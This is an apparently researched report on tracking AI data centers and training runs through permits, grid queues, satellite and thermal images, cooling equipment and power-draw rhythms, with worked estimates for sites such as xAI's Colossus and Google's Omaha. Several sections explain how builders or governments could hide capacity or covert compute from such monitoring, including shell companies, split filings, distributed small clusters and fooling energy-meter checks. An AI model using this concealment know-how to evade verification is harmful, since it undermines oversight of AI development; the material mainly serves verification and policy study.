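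An analyst relying on the permit for those 15 turbines would have misjudged the site's power supply. At 16 megawatts each, the turbines total 240 megawatts. The Greater Memphis Chamber described them as emergency backup, in which case the site's supply in mid-2025 was still about 150 megawatts. Earthjustice, another group that represents the NAACP, wrote that both the turbines and TVA were powering the site by the end of that summer, which would make the total as much as 390 megawatts. The application for round-the-clock operation fits Earthjustice's account better. xAI also did not install all 15 turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, and six months later the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced a request to reduce the permitted number to 12, or 192 megawatts. During those months, the permit gave a correct upper limit on turbine capacity but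 overstated what was installed.

At the second site, Colossus 2 on Tulane Road, the utility's records were even less complete. In May 2025, MLGW said it had discussed supplying between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts of grid power there but was still waiting for a final request. On July 22, it reported supplying about half a megawatt. Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power at 946 megawatts, which is within the range discussed in May but nearly 2,000 times the supply reported in July.

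xAI had put the power plant in another state. On July 16, 2025, its affiliate MZX Tech bought a former Duke power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The NAACP says that xAI and MZX Tech installed turbines there between August and December without permits. According to SELC, the first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbors complained of noise. In a note that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes, Epoch AI suggested that xAI had chosen Mississippi "possibly to get faster approval". The dates support that. Shelby County took about six months to approve 15 turbines, while Mississippi took eight weeks in early 2026 to approve 41.

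xAI applied for the Mississippi permit on January 14, 2026, and the state granted it on March 10. By then 27 unpermitted turbines were already at the site, and a visual investigation had confirmed that more than a dozen were running, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The NAACP sued in April. Its complaint put the capacity of the turbines at 495 megawatts or more. In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*.

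xAI's defense was that Mississippi's regulator had told it in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt. Each sat on a trailer, which made it mobile in the regulator's view, and would stay less than 12 months. On October 19, 2026, a federal court refused the Justice Department's attempt to end the case. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's as well. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its position but ruled that the court did not have to follow it, and that the plant is not a mobile source under federal rules (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The lawsuit continues, with penalties still to be decided.

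Federal regulators made temporary turbines easier to use in a January 2026 rule. SELC reads the rule as confirmation that even portable turbines need permits. That seems right for now, because operators cannot use the rule's exemption for portable turbines that count as nonroad engines until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes standards for them, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. But EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) explains that the rule also created a category, with much lighter monitoring and reporting, for turbines that stay no longer than 24 months. The category includes turbines that could generate perhaps 90 megawatts each. Several training runs could start and finish in 24 months, so a developer could power them with equipment that leaves fewer records than a permanent plant would.

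### Grid queues

A builder that wants grid power has to request it long before the building is ready. The utility or grid operator then studies whether its lines can carry the load and what upgrades they would need. Memphis Light, Gas and Water and the Tennessee Valley Authority require such a study for any request of 5 megawatts or more, and the customer pays for it. In principle, these requests should be the earliest measure of a site's size.

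By mid-2026, large users had asked ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, to connect more than 438,000 megawatts of demand, nearly 90% of it for data centers. ERCOT's record demand was 85,508 megawatts (ERCOT (2026)). Requests had totaled 63,000 megawatts at the end of 2024 and 226,000 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

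Developers will build only a fraction of this. In the spring of 2026, ERCOT had approved about 9,000 megawatts to switch on and had observed 3,900 in operation, or 0.9% of the queue, according to an independent tracker's count in lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*. Some of the gap consists of real projects that are years away. Much of the rest is phantom load, meaning requests that nobody expects to be built in full. A company choosing between five sites can apply at all five, so the queue includes its data center five times until it withdraws four of the requests. Speculators also apply, hoping to sell their place in line to a developer. An observer who treated every request as a planned data center would overestimate the industry's plans several times over, and would probably conclude that every other developer was racing.

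The queue also contains little information about any single company because, according to lli-radar, the only public record is a series of slide decks with totals. ERCOT counts a site as a large user only above 75 megawatts. A 75-megawatt facility with a peak PUE of 1.4 and Abilene's ratio of chips to power could hold about 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days at 30% utilization. A developer could therefore build a cluster big enough for such a run without being counted in the totals.

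Officials have begun to clear out speculative requests. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* mentions a Texas law against companies shopping the same project around several sites, though its rules were still unfinished in late 2025. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a new procedure under which ERCOT will study requests in groups. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that the old procedure suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects and could not handle 225 new requests. ERCOT planned to tell applicants in August how it had classified their projects, and to publish a transmission plan for the first group in fall 2027. If that plan is detailed enough, it could be much more useful to an outsider than the queue, because it will cover projects that have passed some screening, but it will come late for anyone trying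 to anticipate a training run in 2027.

Federal regulators want faster grid connections, which would give rivals less notice of a new site. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to address five categories of reform and gave them until August 17 to respond (Linklaters). A national rule would have taken two to five years, according to the American Action Forum. In December 2025, FERC had already told one of the six operators, PJM in the mid-Atlantic, to accommodate data centers that sit beside their own power plants.

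### What hides the owner or the size

Forming a shell company is the cheapest way for a developer to keep its name off a filing. It costs a few hundred dollars, and developers often have tax or financing reasons to do it anyway. CTC Property LLC holds xAI's turbine permit in Memphis. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *DFW20B FIT-OUT* (2026) lists the owner as C1 Freestone 1, LLC. In South Carolina, regulators handled the air permit for a Spartanburg compute center under the name Valara Holdings.

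A persistent reader can usually find out who is behind these names. CTC's notice for the wastewater plant mentions the "xAI Colossus data center", and its turbine permit covers an address on the same road as the old factory. The Texas form includes the owner's street address, so a reader can check which other companies use that address. Epoch AI names the companies behind the five largest sites it tracks, but this is weak evidence because nobody can list the sites that stayed hidden. Finding the owner doesn't identify the tenant, which is a bigger problem when developers rent most of their compute.

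Non-disclosure agreements keep a project out of public discussion while a company negotiates over land, power and taxes. Local officials who sign one may know for months which company is involved and how much power it wants, but be unable to tell their colleagues. According to SELC, officials in Memphis spent months in closed-door talks with xAI, though it is unclear whether they had signed such an agreement. Secrecy has few drawbacks at first but can make the opposition fiercer. Opponents in Memphis requested records, hired planes and filed appeals, and their campaign produced most of the public evidence about xAI's power supply. A builder that answered questions early would probably have attracted less scrutiny.

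A builder can also split a project into several filings. On August 4, 2026, the owner of DFW20B registered a second data center building next door, DFW20C, as a separate project with the same floor area, dates and $100 million cost. Someone who found only one entry would miss half of that day's filings, though the consecutive letters make the two buildings easy to link. Companies usually have ordinary reasons for filing in phases, as xAI did when it requested its grid power in two steps of 150 megawatts. Split filings mainly affect early estimates, which tend to be too low.

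EPA may soon make the air permit less useful as an early warning. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have the permit (Roth and Fisher, 2026, *EPA Proposes New Rule Clarifying "Begin Actual Construction"*). Construction of a data hall could then be well under way before its generators appeared in any filing.

On-site power hides the most, since a utility has no record of electricity it does not supply. In Texas, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process. But on-site power is also the most expensive and conspicuous way to hide, because the builder has to buy a power plant, which is noisy, visible from the air and normally subject to an air permit. In the Southaven case, the NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which is about $45 million a year for one violation, or $1.2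 billion if a court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power implies that Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion, so a company might accept even the larger penalty to start several months earlier.

Some records are public but not online. Shelby County let people inspect the application behind its April 2026 notice at a county office during working hours. South Carolina directed readers to an office in Columbia for the Spartanburg permit (SCDES's *Response to Comments on Air Quality*). This makes a site harder to find by searching the web, but a rival company could send someone to read the records.

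A rival's data center abroad may have no public permit file. Epoch AI says that publication rules vary especially widely between countries, and that without permits it can't see as far into a site's future. The main substitute is often the company's own announcements, and their dates can change. In October 2024, the builder Khazna said that a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later it gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase. An American developer judging a Chinese competitor's pace would have to rely much more on photographs of its sites.

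## Satellite and aerial images

Anyone can buy satellite photographs of a data center, even where the local government publishes no permits. Photographs show what is on the ground, so they can reveal that a project has stalled or gone further than its permits allow, as aerial photographs of xAI's turbines in Memphis did. But they show only the outside of a building. A rival has to estimate the number of chips inside from the roof, the machinery around the walls and the electrical yard, and each step adds error.

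### Free and paid images

Images differ mainly in how much ground one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days at 10 meters per pixel, and anyone can download the images free. The 126,425-square-foot building planned for the Abilene campus would fill about 117 pixels, which is enough to see it go up but not to identify the equipment beside it. Epoch AI has used these images to measure the land area of Colossus 1, Abilene and Meta's planned Hyperion campus.

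Paid satellite images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor have pixels that each cover 30 to 50 centimeters of ground. About 30 centimeters is the best that commercial satellites offer, according to Quartz (2026). Drones fly much lower, and Quartz mentions one company whose drone images have pixels of 2.8 centimeters.

Small pixels matter mostly because of fans. Analysts estimate a data center's power by counting and measuring the fans on its cooling equipment. At Google's data center in Omaha, the fans on the cooling towers are 5.5 meters across:

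| Image | Pixel size | Pixels across one 5.5-meter fan | What an analyst can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 m | About half | Land clearing, foundations, roofs |
| Commercial satellite | 50 cm | 11 | Substations, generators, cooling towers |
| Best commercial satellite | 30 cm | 18 | Number of fans on each cooling unit |
| Drone | 2.8 cm | About 200 | Exact type of equipment |

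Some cooling units have many much smaller fans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these fans are generally distinct only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

The federation puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image of a site at hundreds to several thousand dollars. That can stop a volunteer, but it would be a trivial expense for a company that spends billions on chips. Timing is a bigger constraint. Old images are easier to get than new ones, and cloud or smoke can spoil an image ordered for a particular week. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry draws on only five high-resolution images.

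### Finding a site

Analysts usually start with a tip rather than by scanning the countryside, because from above a data center can look like any other large industrial building. After *The New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find other sites during a search. While looking in an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, Epoch AI's analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

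Once analysts have a candidate, they look for equipment that a warehouse or factory would not have in the same combination:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators are plainer boxes without fans, in a row along the wall, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which steps down the voltage of power from the grid, is usually a gray slab covered with metal frames and transformers.

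A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Substations vary more in appearance than the other identifying features. In China they are often inside a rectangular building, with only the cables showing, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors to control the temperature. A substation can also belong to a neighboring factory.

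Analysts rely on tips to know where to look, so images are least useful in China, where they would matter most to an American developer. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of its 86 sites are in China, and attributes this to what people can verify from open sources. China had far more than three AI data centers' worth of chips, according to the estimates in the chip records. A satellite can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, but fewer public documents and appeals by neighbors are available to help analysts locate Chinese sites.

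An agreement could supply the missing tips. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes doing the same for data centers, perhaps with a promise not to interfere with each other's observation, like the one in the START nuclear arms treaty. Each party would list its sites, and the others would check the list against photographs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers images useful for finding undeclared sites too, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspicious ones. Without inspections, the other parties might never learn what a suspicious building is used for.

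### Following construction

Images are most useful while a site is being built. Builders clear the land, then add the foundations, steel frame, roof, walls, and finally the cooling and electrical equipment. Free Sentinel-2 images are good enough to follow the early stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, images of the bare foundations may also show how many rows of server racks the builder plans, which the roof later hides.

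The federation says that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it covers take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, and projects that xAI's Colossus 2 will be the fastest. A rival that watches for land clearing therefore has at least several months' notice of new capacity, and often more than a year.

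The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements about its data center at Ajman, whose announced opening slipped by more than a year, with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth. In its first statement, in October 2024, Khazna accurately said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the statement shows the perimeter and a dark line of disturbed soil, which turned out to be the start of a road.

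On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but the images do not fit this claim. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end. Images from May 28 and June 10 show workers still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete slabs. The metal frames were nearing completion only in late August, when the foundation at the eastern end was still exposed. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the federation acknowledges. Even so, the April image was enough to show that the original opening date, the third quarter of 2025, was unrealistic. The revised date fits the images much better.

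This kind of correction is valuable to a company that fears being overtaken, since announcements tend to overstate how far construction has progressed. Images can also show that construction has stopped. Epoch AI dates a pause in the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin to January 2025. Satellite images would be a good way to verify an agreement between rivals to stop adding capacity.

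Images are worse at showing when a finished building starts operating. At Omaha, Epoch AI judged that the first building started in April 2024, because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment outside had looked finished for five. It put the start of the second building in November 2024, eight months after the roof was complete, but said it was confident only the following April. For the third building, an image from mid-May 2026 showed minimal work remaining, and Epoch AI assumed a start on June 30. These are reasonable inferences from the usual order of work, but each could be wrong by months, since a delay in delivering chips, for instance, would not be visible from above.

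### Measuring power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, and the builder has to install enough cooling to remove it. The two most common types of outdoor equipment work differently. A cooling tower evaporates water under a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller circulates a refrigerant and blows air across it with many small fans. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas then convert capacity into power:

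IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the chips, such as power supplies and lights. The cooling capacity therefore has to be somewhat larger than the IT power, though smaller than the total facility power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60–80% of a data center's non-IT electricity. If so, the other 20–40% mostly ends up as extra heat. With a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2, non-IT power is 20% of IT power, and the extra heat is 4–8% of it. The cooling overhead would then be 1.04–1.08.

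In Epoch AI's example, an aerial photograph of a building at Google's Omaha site shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or about 212 megawatts, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

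The match is close, but it confirms only the capacity of the towers. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by the overhead range above gives an implied IT power of 195 to 202 megawatts. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists each building at 79 megawatts, about 40% of that. Google may have installed spare cooling or left room for hotter chips later. Someone who counted the towers correctly and applied the formula would have overestimated the building's computing power by a factor of about 2.5. Cooling capacity, like the generators on an air permit, gives only an upper limit, and the actual load can be far lower.

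### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has checked its model against other evidence. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned a site's actual cooling capacity. In cases where it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that would mean an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

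The model is probably slightly less accurate than the comparison with reference values indicates, because Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model partly on the same data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

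Combining several sources helps in estimating a building's power. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy. The estimates agree well given that the operator publishes no running total, but the 51-megawatt gap between the lowest and highest is large when converted to chips. At a peak PUE of 1.4 and Abilene's ratio of chips to power, it could run about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the cluster in the 97-day example.

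The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, Epoch AI mistook a set of large fan units for cooling towers and calculated that one building used 1.5 gigawatts. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size because they do not evaporate water. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building that size. An estimate only twice the true figure might have seemed plausible and gone unnoticed.

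Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's method puts its power capacity at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published plan for 300. At CoreWeave's ratio of power to chips, that range corresponds to about 136,000 to 340,000 chips. The substations were more informative. The federation noticed a third substation about the same size as the utility's 150-megawatt one and inferred that it would supply about as much power, which matches the second 150 megawatts that xAI had requested. This comparison requires a labeled substation nearby.

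### What the skeptics get right

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could monitor AI compute, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. The federation summarizes their argument as being that the number and type of chips and a site's power consumption are all difficult to determine from an image. It replied that images can still independently verify visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible and differ mainly on how useful a broad estimate is.

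Heim and Pilz are plainly right about chip type. Epoch AI usually infers the type from a company's recent purchases and an assumed one-quarter lag, and its estimates for Omaha depend heavily on this inference. It estimates that every building there has 79 megawatts of IT power, but that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, from 2026, has 111,000. It projects about 400,000 for a fifth building in 2028. Google could also replace the chips in the first building with the type used in the third, nearly tripling the first building's computing power without changing anything on the roof.

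The chip count then follows from the power and the assumed type:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74 for the two overheads, which cover the processors, memory, networking and other equipment around the AI chips. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts of IT power, so 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 of them. Any error in the power estimate or the chip type carries over to the count. Statements by the owner often supply details that the images don't show. In a note about Colossus 2, reported by 404 Media, Epoch AI observed that the turbines looked connected and that little construction remained around them. It concluded from this and from Elon Musk's earlier posts that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating. The image supported the claim that the site had power,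 but the number of chips must have come from Musk.

As Heim and Pilz point out, an image also can't show how much power a site was drawing when it was taken. Fans look much the same in a photograph at any speed, so the image shows only the most the site could draw.

An observer who wants only an upper limit on computing capacity can work around these gaps by assuming the best chips available. At 30% utilization, Omaha's first building would need about 49 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP with the chips Epoch AI attributes to it, but about 18 days with the chips Epoch AI attributes to the third building. A cautious rival would plan for 18 days, though assuming the best chips makes everyone's capacity look larger than it is.

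*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further than Heim and Pilz and argues that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of data centers. Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that over 80% of the industry's power went to other computing, and concludes that tracking data centers would mean monitoring many irrelevant buildings. It acknowledges that cooling equipment for AI chips may look different from other data centers' equipment but says a government could hide the difference fairly easily. That seems too pessimistic for gigawatt sites, whose cooling equipment is enormous, but is probably right for sites of a few megawatts.

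### Thermal images

Thermal cameras record the heat a surface gives off, so they might show whether a finished data center is running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, since chips produce so much heat. In Memphis, a thermal camera on a plane has already shown which of xAI's turbines were operating, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a site is active. But planes and drones need access to the airspace, which a rival would not have over China.

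SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with 3.5-meter pixels. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a pitch to investors, SatVu says that its satellites can detect when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before any public announcement. It also says that they can show which substation units are under load, and that they monitor continuously in any weather. If the first claim is true, the images would fill the gap of several months in the dates at Omaha.

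The public evidence for the claim is thin. The article illustrates it with one image, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. When SatVu released the image in December 2025, it described the contents as "near-real-time activity", according to Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025). But Payload, a space industry publication, reported that SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, took the image before its camera failed. HotSat-1 operated only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The image was therefore about two years old when SatVu released it, and the company had no working thermal satellite of its own at the time.

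The Rockdale image is fair evidence that the camera can detect working cooling and electrical equipment at a big computing site. To show that it can also detect when a site starts operating, SatVu would need images from before and after a known start date. A bitcoin mine is also easier to interpret than a partly filled AI data center would be, because it contains thousands of machines that usually run at full power.

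SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) shows the satellite's first images, which cover energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia but no data center. The Cuban image comes closest to a test of early detection. It shows an oil refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products refined from domestic crude. This is encouraging, but a single case chosen by the seller doesn't show how often the method would miss a start or report a false one. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat signatures from data centers to be visible at 3.5-meter resolution, but it leaves the testing to future research.

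HotSat-2 orbits at about 500 kilometers, so it can't watch any site continuously. WMO's *HOTSAT-2* lists it as the second of seven planned satellites, and the full set would shorten the gaps between visits. Cloud also blocks its view, because it images in infrared. The satellite crosses the equator northbound at noon, when the sun has been heating every roof in the picture, so its night pass would probably give a cleaner reading. Its pixels are 3.5 meters wide, so one of Google's 5.5-meter fans spans less than two of them. An analyst could see that a bank of cooling towers was warm but would struggle to tell which fans were turning.

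### What hides a site

The simplest way to defeat the cooling model is to have no recognizable cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard data centers already do this, apparently without intending to deceive. Their cooling systems are hard to analyze from directly above, which leaves a gap in Epoch AI's coverage. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Other operators also put part of their cooling indoors, usually water-cooled chillers, but these normally need cooling towers outside to release the heat, so the site can still be recognized.

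Reusing an existing building removes the early warning, because there is no land to clear or roof to put on. The free images that work so well at Ajman would show almost nothing. Colossus 1 began as an empty factory but became conspicuous once xAI surrounded it with substations, turbines and cooling equipment, as any site with 200,000 chips would. A company that put a small cluster into a working factory could avoid attracting attention even then, because the building would already have a substation and some ventilation, and a few new units on the roof would look like ordinary maintenance.

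Dividing the chips among many small sites is the most worrying way to hide a training run, because it does not require unusual buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and that a government could probably hide one wherever it liked. It cites a 2023 estimate that some 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. A small cluster could go into any of them without changing the outside much.

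Dividing a run this way slows communication between sites. Methods for training across distant clusters have improved, mainly by having each cluster work alone for many steps before exchanging results, but the academic experiments that the paper cites used fairly small models. The paper supposes, for illustration, that twenty sites of 5,000 chips would cost 30% more than one site of 100,000, which a determined government could easily afford. At 30% utilization, the single site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under 20 days. If the extra cost came from a longer run, the twenty sites would take about 25 days.

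Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, argued that each data center used in decentralized training would still be too big to keep secret, and that so few companies own large numbers of chips that governments could watch them all. The argument about size holds for the very largest runs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP on 5,000-chip clusters would need 400 of them to finish in about 100 days, even with no loss of efficiency, and someone would probably notice. But the argument has weakened for smaller runs since most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to need less than 10²⁶ FLOP. One cluster of 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold Anthropic now recommends, in 39 days without exchanging data with another site. It would use less power than many of the ordinary data centers that satellites photograph every week, so an analyst would have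 no reason to examine it more closely.

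## Power draw

A meter on a data center's supply would show how much power the site is drawing, whereas a photograph shows at most how much it could draw. The power drawn, in megawatts, limits how many chips can be working, which helps in estimating the size of a training run. Second-to-second variation helps identify the kind of work, because pretraining makes a site's power rise and fall in a steady rhythm and answering customers' requests does not. A rival developer normally can't get these readings unless the site's owner consents or somebody leaks them.

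### Who has the readings

Utilities meter their customers to bill them, and grid operators install faster instruments to investigate disturbances. The usual fast instrument, a phasor measurement unit, reports 30 or 60 times a second, according to Cheerla's *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of 160 documents on how data centers behave on the grid. Instruments at a site's grid connection record only its total draw, so a drop can look the same whether the chips have less work or the site has switched to its own backup supply.

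The owner has far more detailed power data. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in which every rack's power supply reports its draw, averaged over one second, and the operators log a reading every few seconds. The readings were consistently higher than those from an oscilloscope wired to the rack, so the operators corrected them by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. An inspector with permission could fit a separate meter that the owner doesn't control.

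Utilities generally treat a single customer's readings as private, and published studies usually don't name the customer. Cheerla lists 19 published field observations of data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and only one names the company (Meta). The Memphis utility's public figures for xAI were an exception, but they were only totals.

### From megawatts to compute

Analysts can roughly estimate the number of working chips from a site's average power draw over a day, using much the same arithmetic they apply to cooling equipment. Power draw is a better starting point than cooling capacity because it excludes idle equipment, but the type of chip is still uncertain. The planners of the GB200 cluster calculated that a 150-megawatt site could hold 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, with the GB200s doing 1.9 times as much work in total. Operators also choose how hard to run their chips. Capping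 a GB200 at 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 reduced its speed by 5% and its power use by 17%.

Power readings would date the opening of a building much better than photographs, though not necessarily the start of a run inside it.

An inspector with a trusted meter might still hope to catch hidden work from its energy use, since every operation costs some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing an energy total can rule out. They assumed that the developer declares its work, that the declared work really ran, and that nobody can tamper with the meter. The total energy then has three parts, which are the declared work, any hidden work, and overhead such as idle power and cooling. The meter records only their sum, which gives this limit:

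hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The limit is loose because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, how far the data travel through memory, and the voltage. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the researchers measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. If the inspector can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, which is still a factor of two. A hidden operation might use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

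In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about how much energy that work uses could conceal hidden work equal to about 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about overhead adds another 26%, so the meter reading could be consistent with hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because it counts capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip does 8-bit ones twice as fast.) This assumes that every uncertain quantity simultaneously takes the value that would conceal the most work, which may be impossible. In a demonstration, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. If that carried over to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

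If the inspector also reruns the declared work on separate hardware, the share of capacity that could be hidden falls to 34% in the worst case. It falls to 7.1% if the hidden work uses at least as much energy as the two real language-model workloads measured, and to 5.9% if the inspector can also rule out the low overhead of a cold chip. But rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to observe from outside. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays near 100%. Even 5.9% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s would be enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days. The measurements come from the built-in sensors of a single chip model. An outside meter would also include cooling and conversion losses, which would allow more work to be hidden. Energy totals therefore look like a poor way to enforce a compute threshold.

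### The iteration cadence

A training run's power draw rises and falls with each iteration, a pattern called the iteration cadence. The chips process a batch of data at nearly full power, then pause to exchange results. An H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when the exchange begins, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper that proposes a new kind of power supply. Because thousands of chips work in step, their power drops coincide and the whole site's power dips.

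The dip is shallower across the whole job. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled training power as a cycle of about one second, with computing filling 55–80% of each cycle and power falling by about 30% for the rest. Cycles can be slower in real runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which power swung by tens of megawatts per data center, at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds.

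During inference, server groups don't fluctuate in sync. Servers add and drop customers' requests at every step, so the work per step keeps changing, and the groups don't need to wait for one another. The difference in power swings between inference and synchronized training therefore grows with scale. If a hundred groups fluctuate independently, their total power varies only about ten times as much as one group's, because most of the fluctuations cancel, while the total for a hundred synchronized groups varies a hundred times as much. Much of reinforcement learning would look like inference on a power meter.

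### Oscillations on real grids

Grid engineers have already recorded such rhythms. Over a year, instruments on the network of Dominion, a Virginia utility, showed data-center load cycling at about 0.40 hertz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook the swings for a stability problem. Cheerla attributes them to the workload, but the published account leaves out whose workload it was and whether it was training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the system.

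Some utilities now limit swings in power draw. Southern Company allows a large customer at most 10 megawatts of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, the range where training swings usually fall. To enforce such a rule, a utility has to measure the same signal that would reveal a training run. A modest cluster would stay under the limit. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents draws about 23 megawatts, so a 30% dip is only 7 megawatts.

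Power draw that cycles at the rate expected of a training run doesn't prove that training is taking place. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a 2023 case in which power electronics in a Midwest data center accidentally cycled once a second, and the pulses set off a faster oscillation in the surrounding grid. Someone looking for a one-second cycle could have mistaken that site for a training cluster.

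Strong power oscillations travel through the grid, so a rival has some chance of detecting one without anyone's consent. In 2019 a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a swing of 200 megawatts at 0.25 hertz, which caused a swing of 50 megawatts in New England. The eastern grid has natural modes of oscillation near that frequency, which help a disturbance spread. A swing of tens of megawatts at one hertz would probably fade over a much shorter distance, and a rival could not tell from a distant sensor which of several data centers had caused it.

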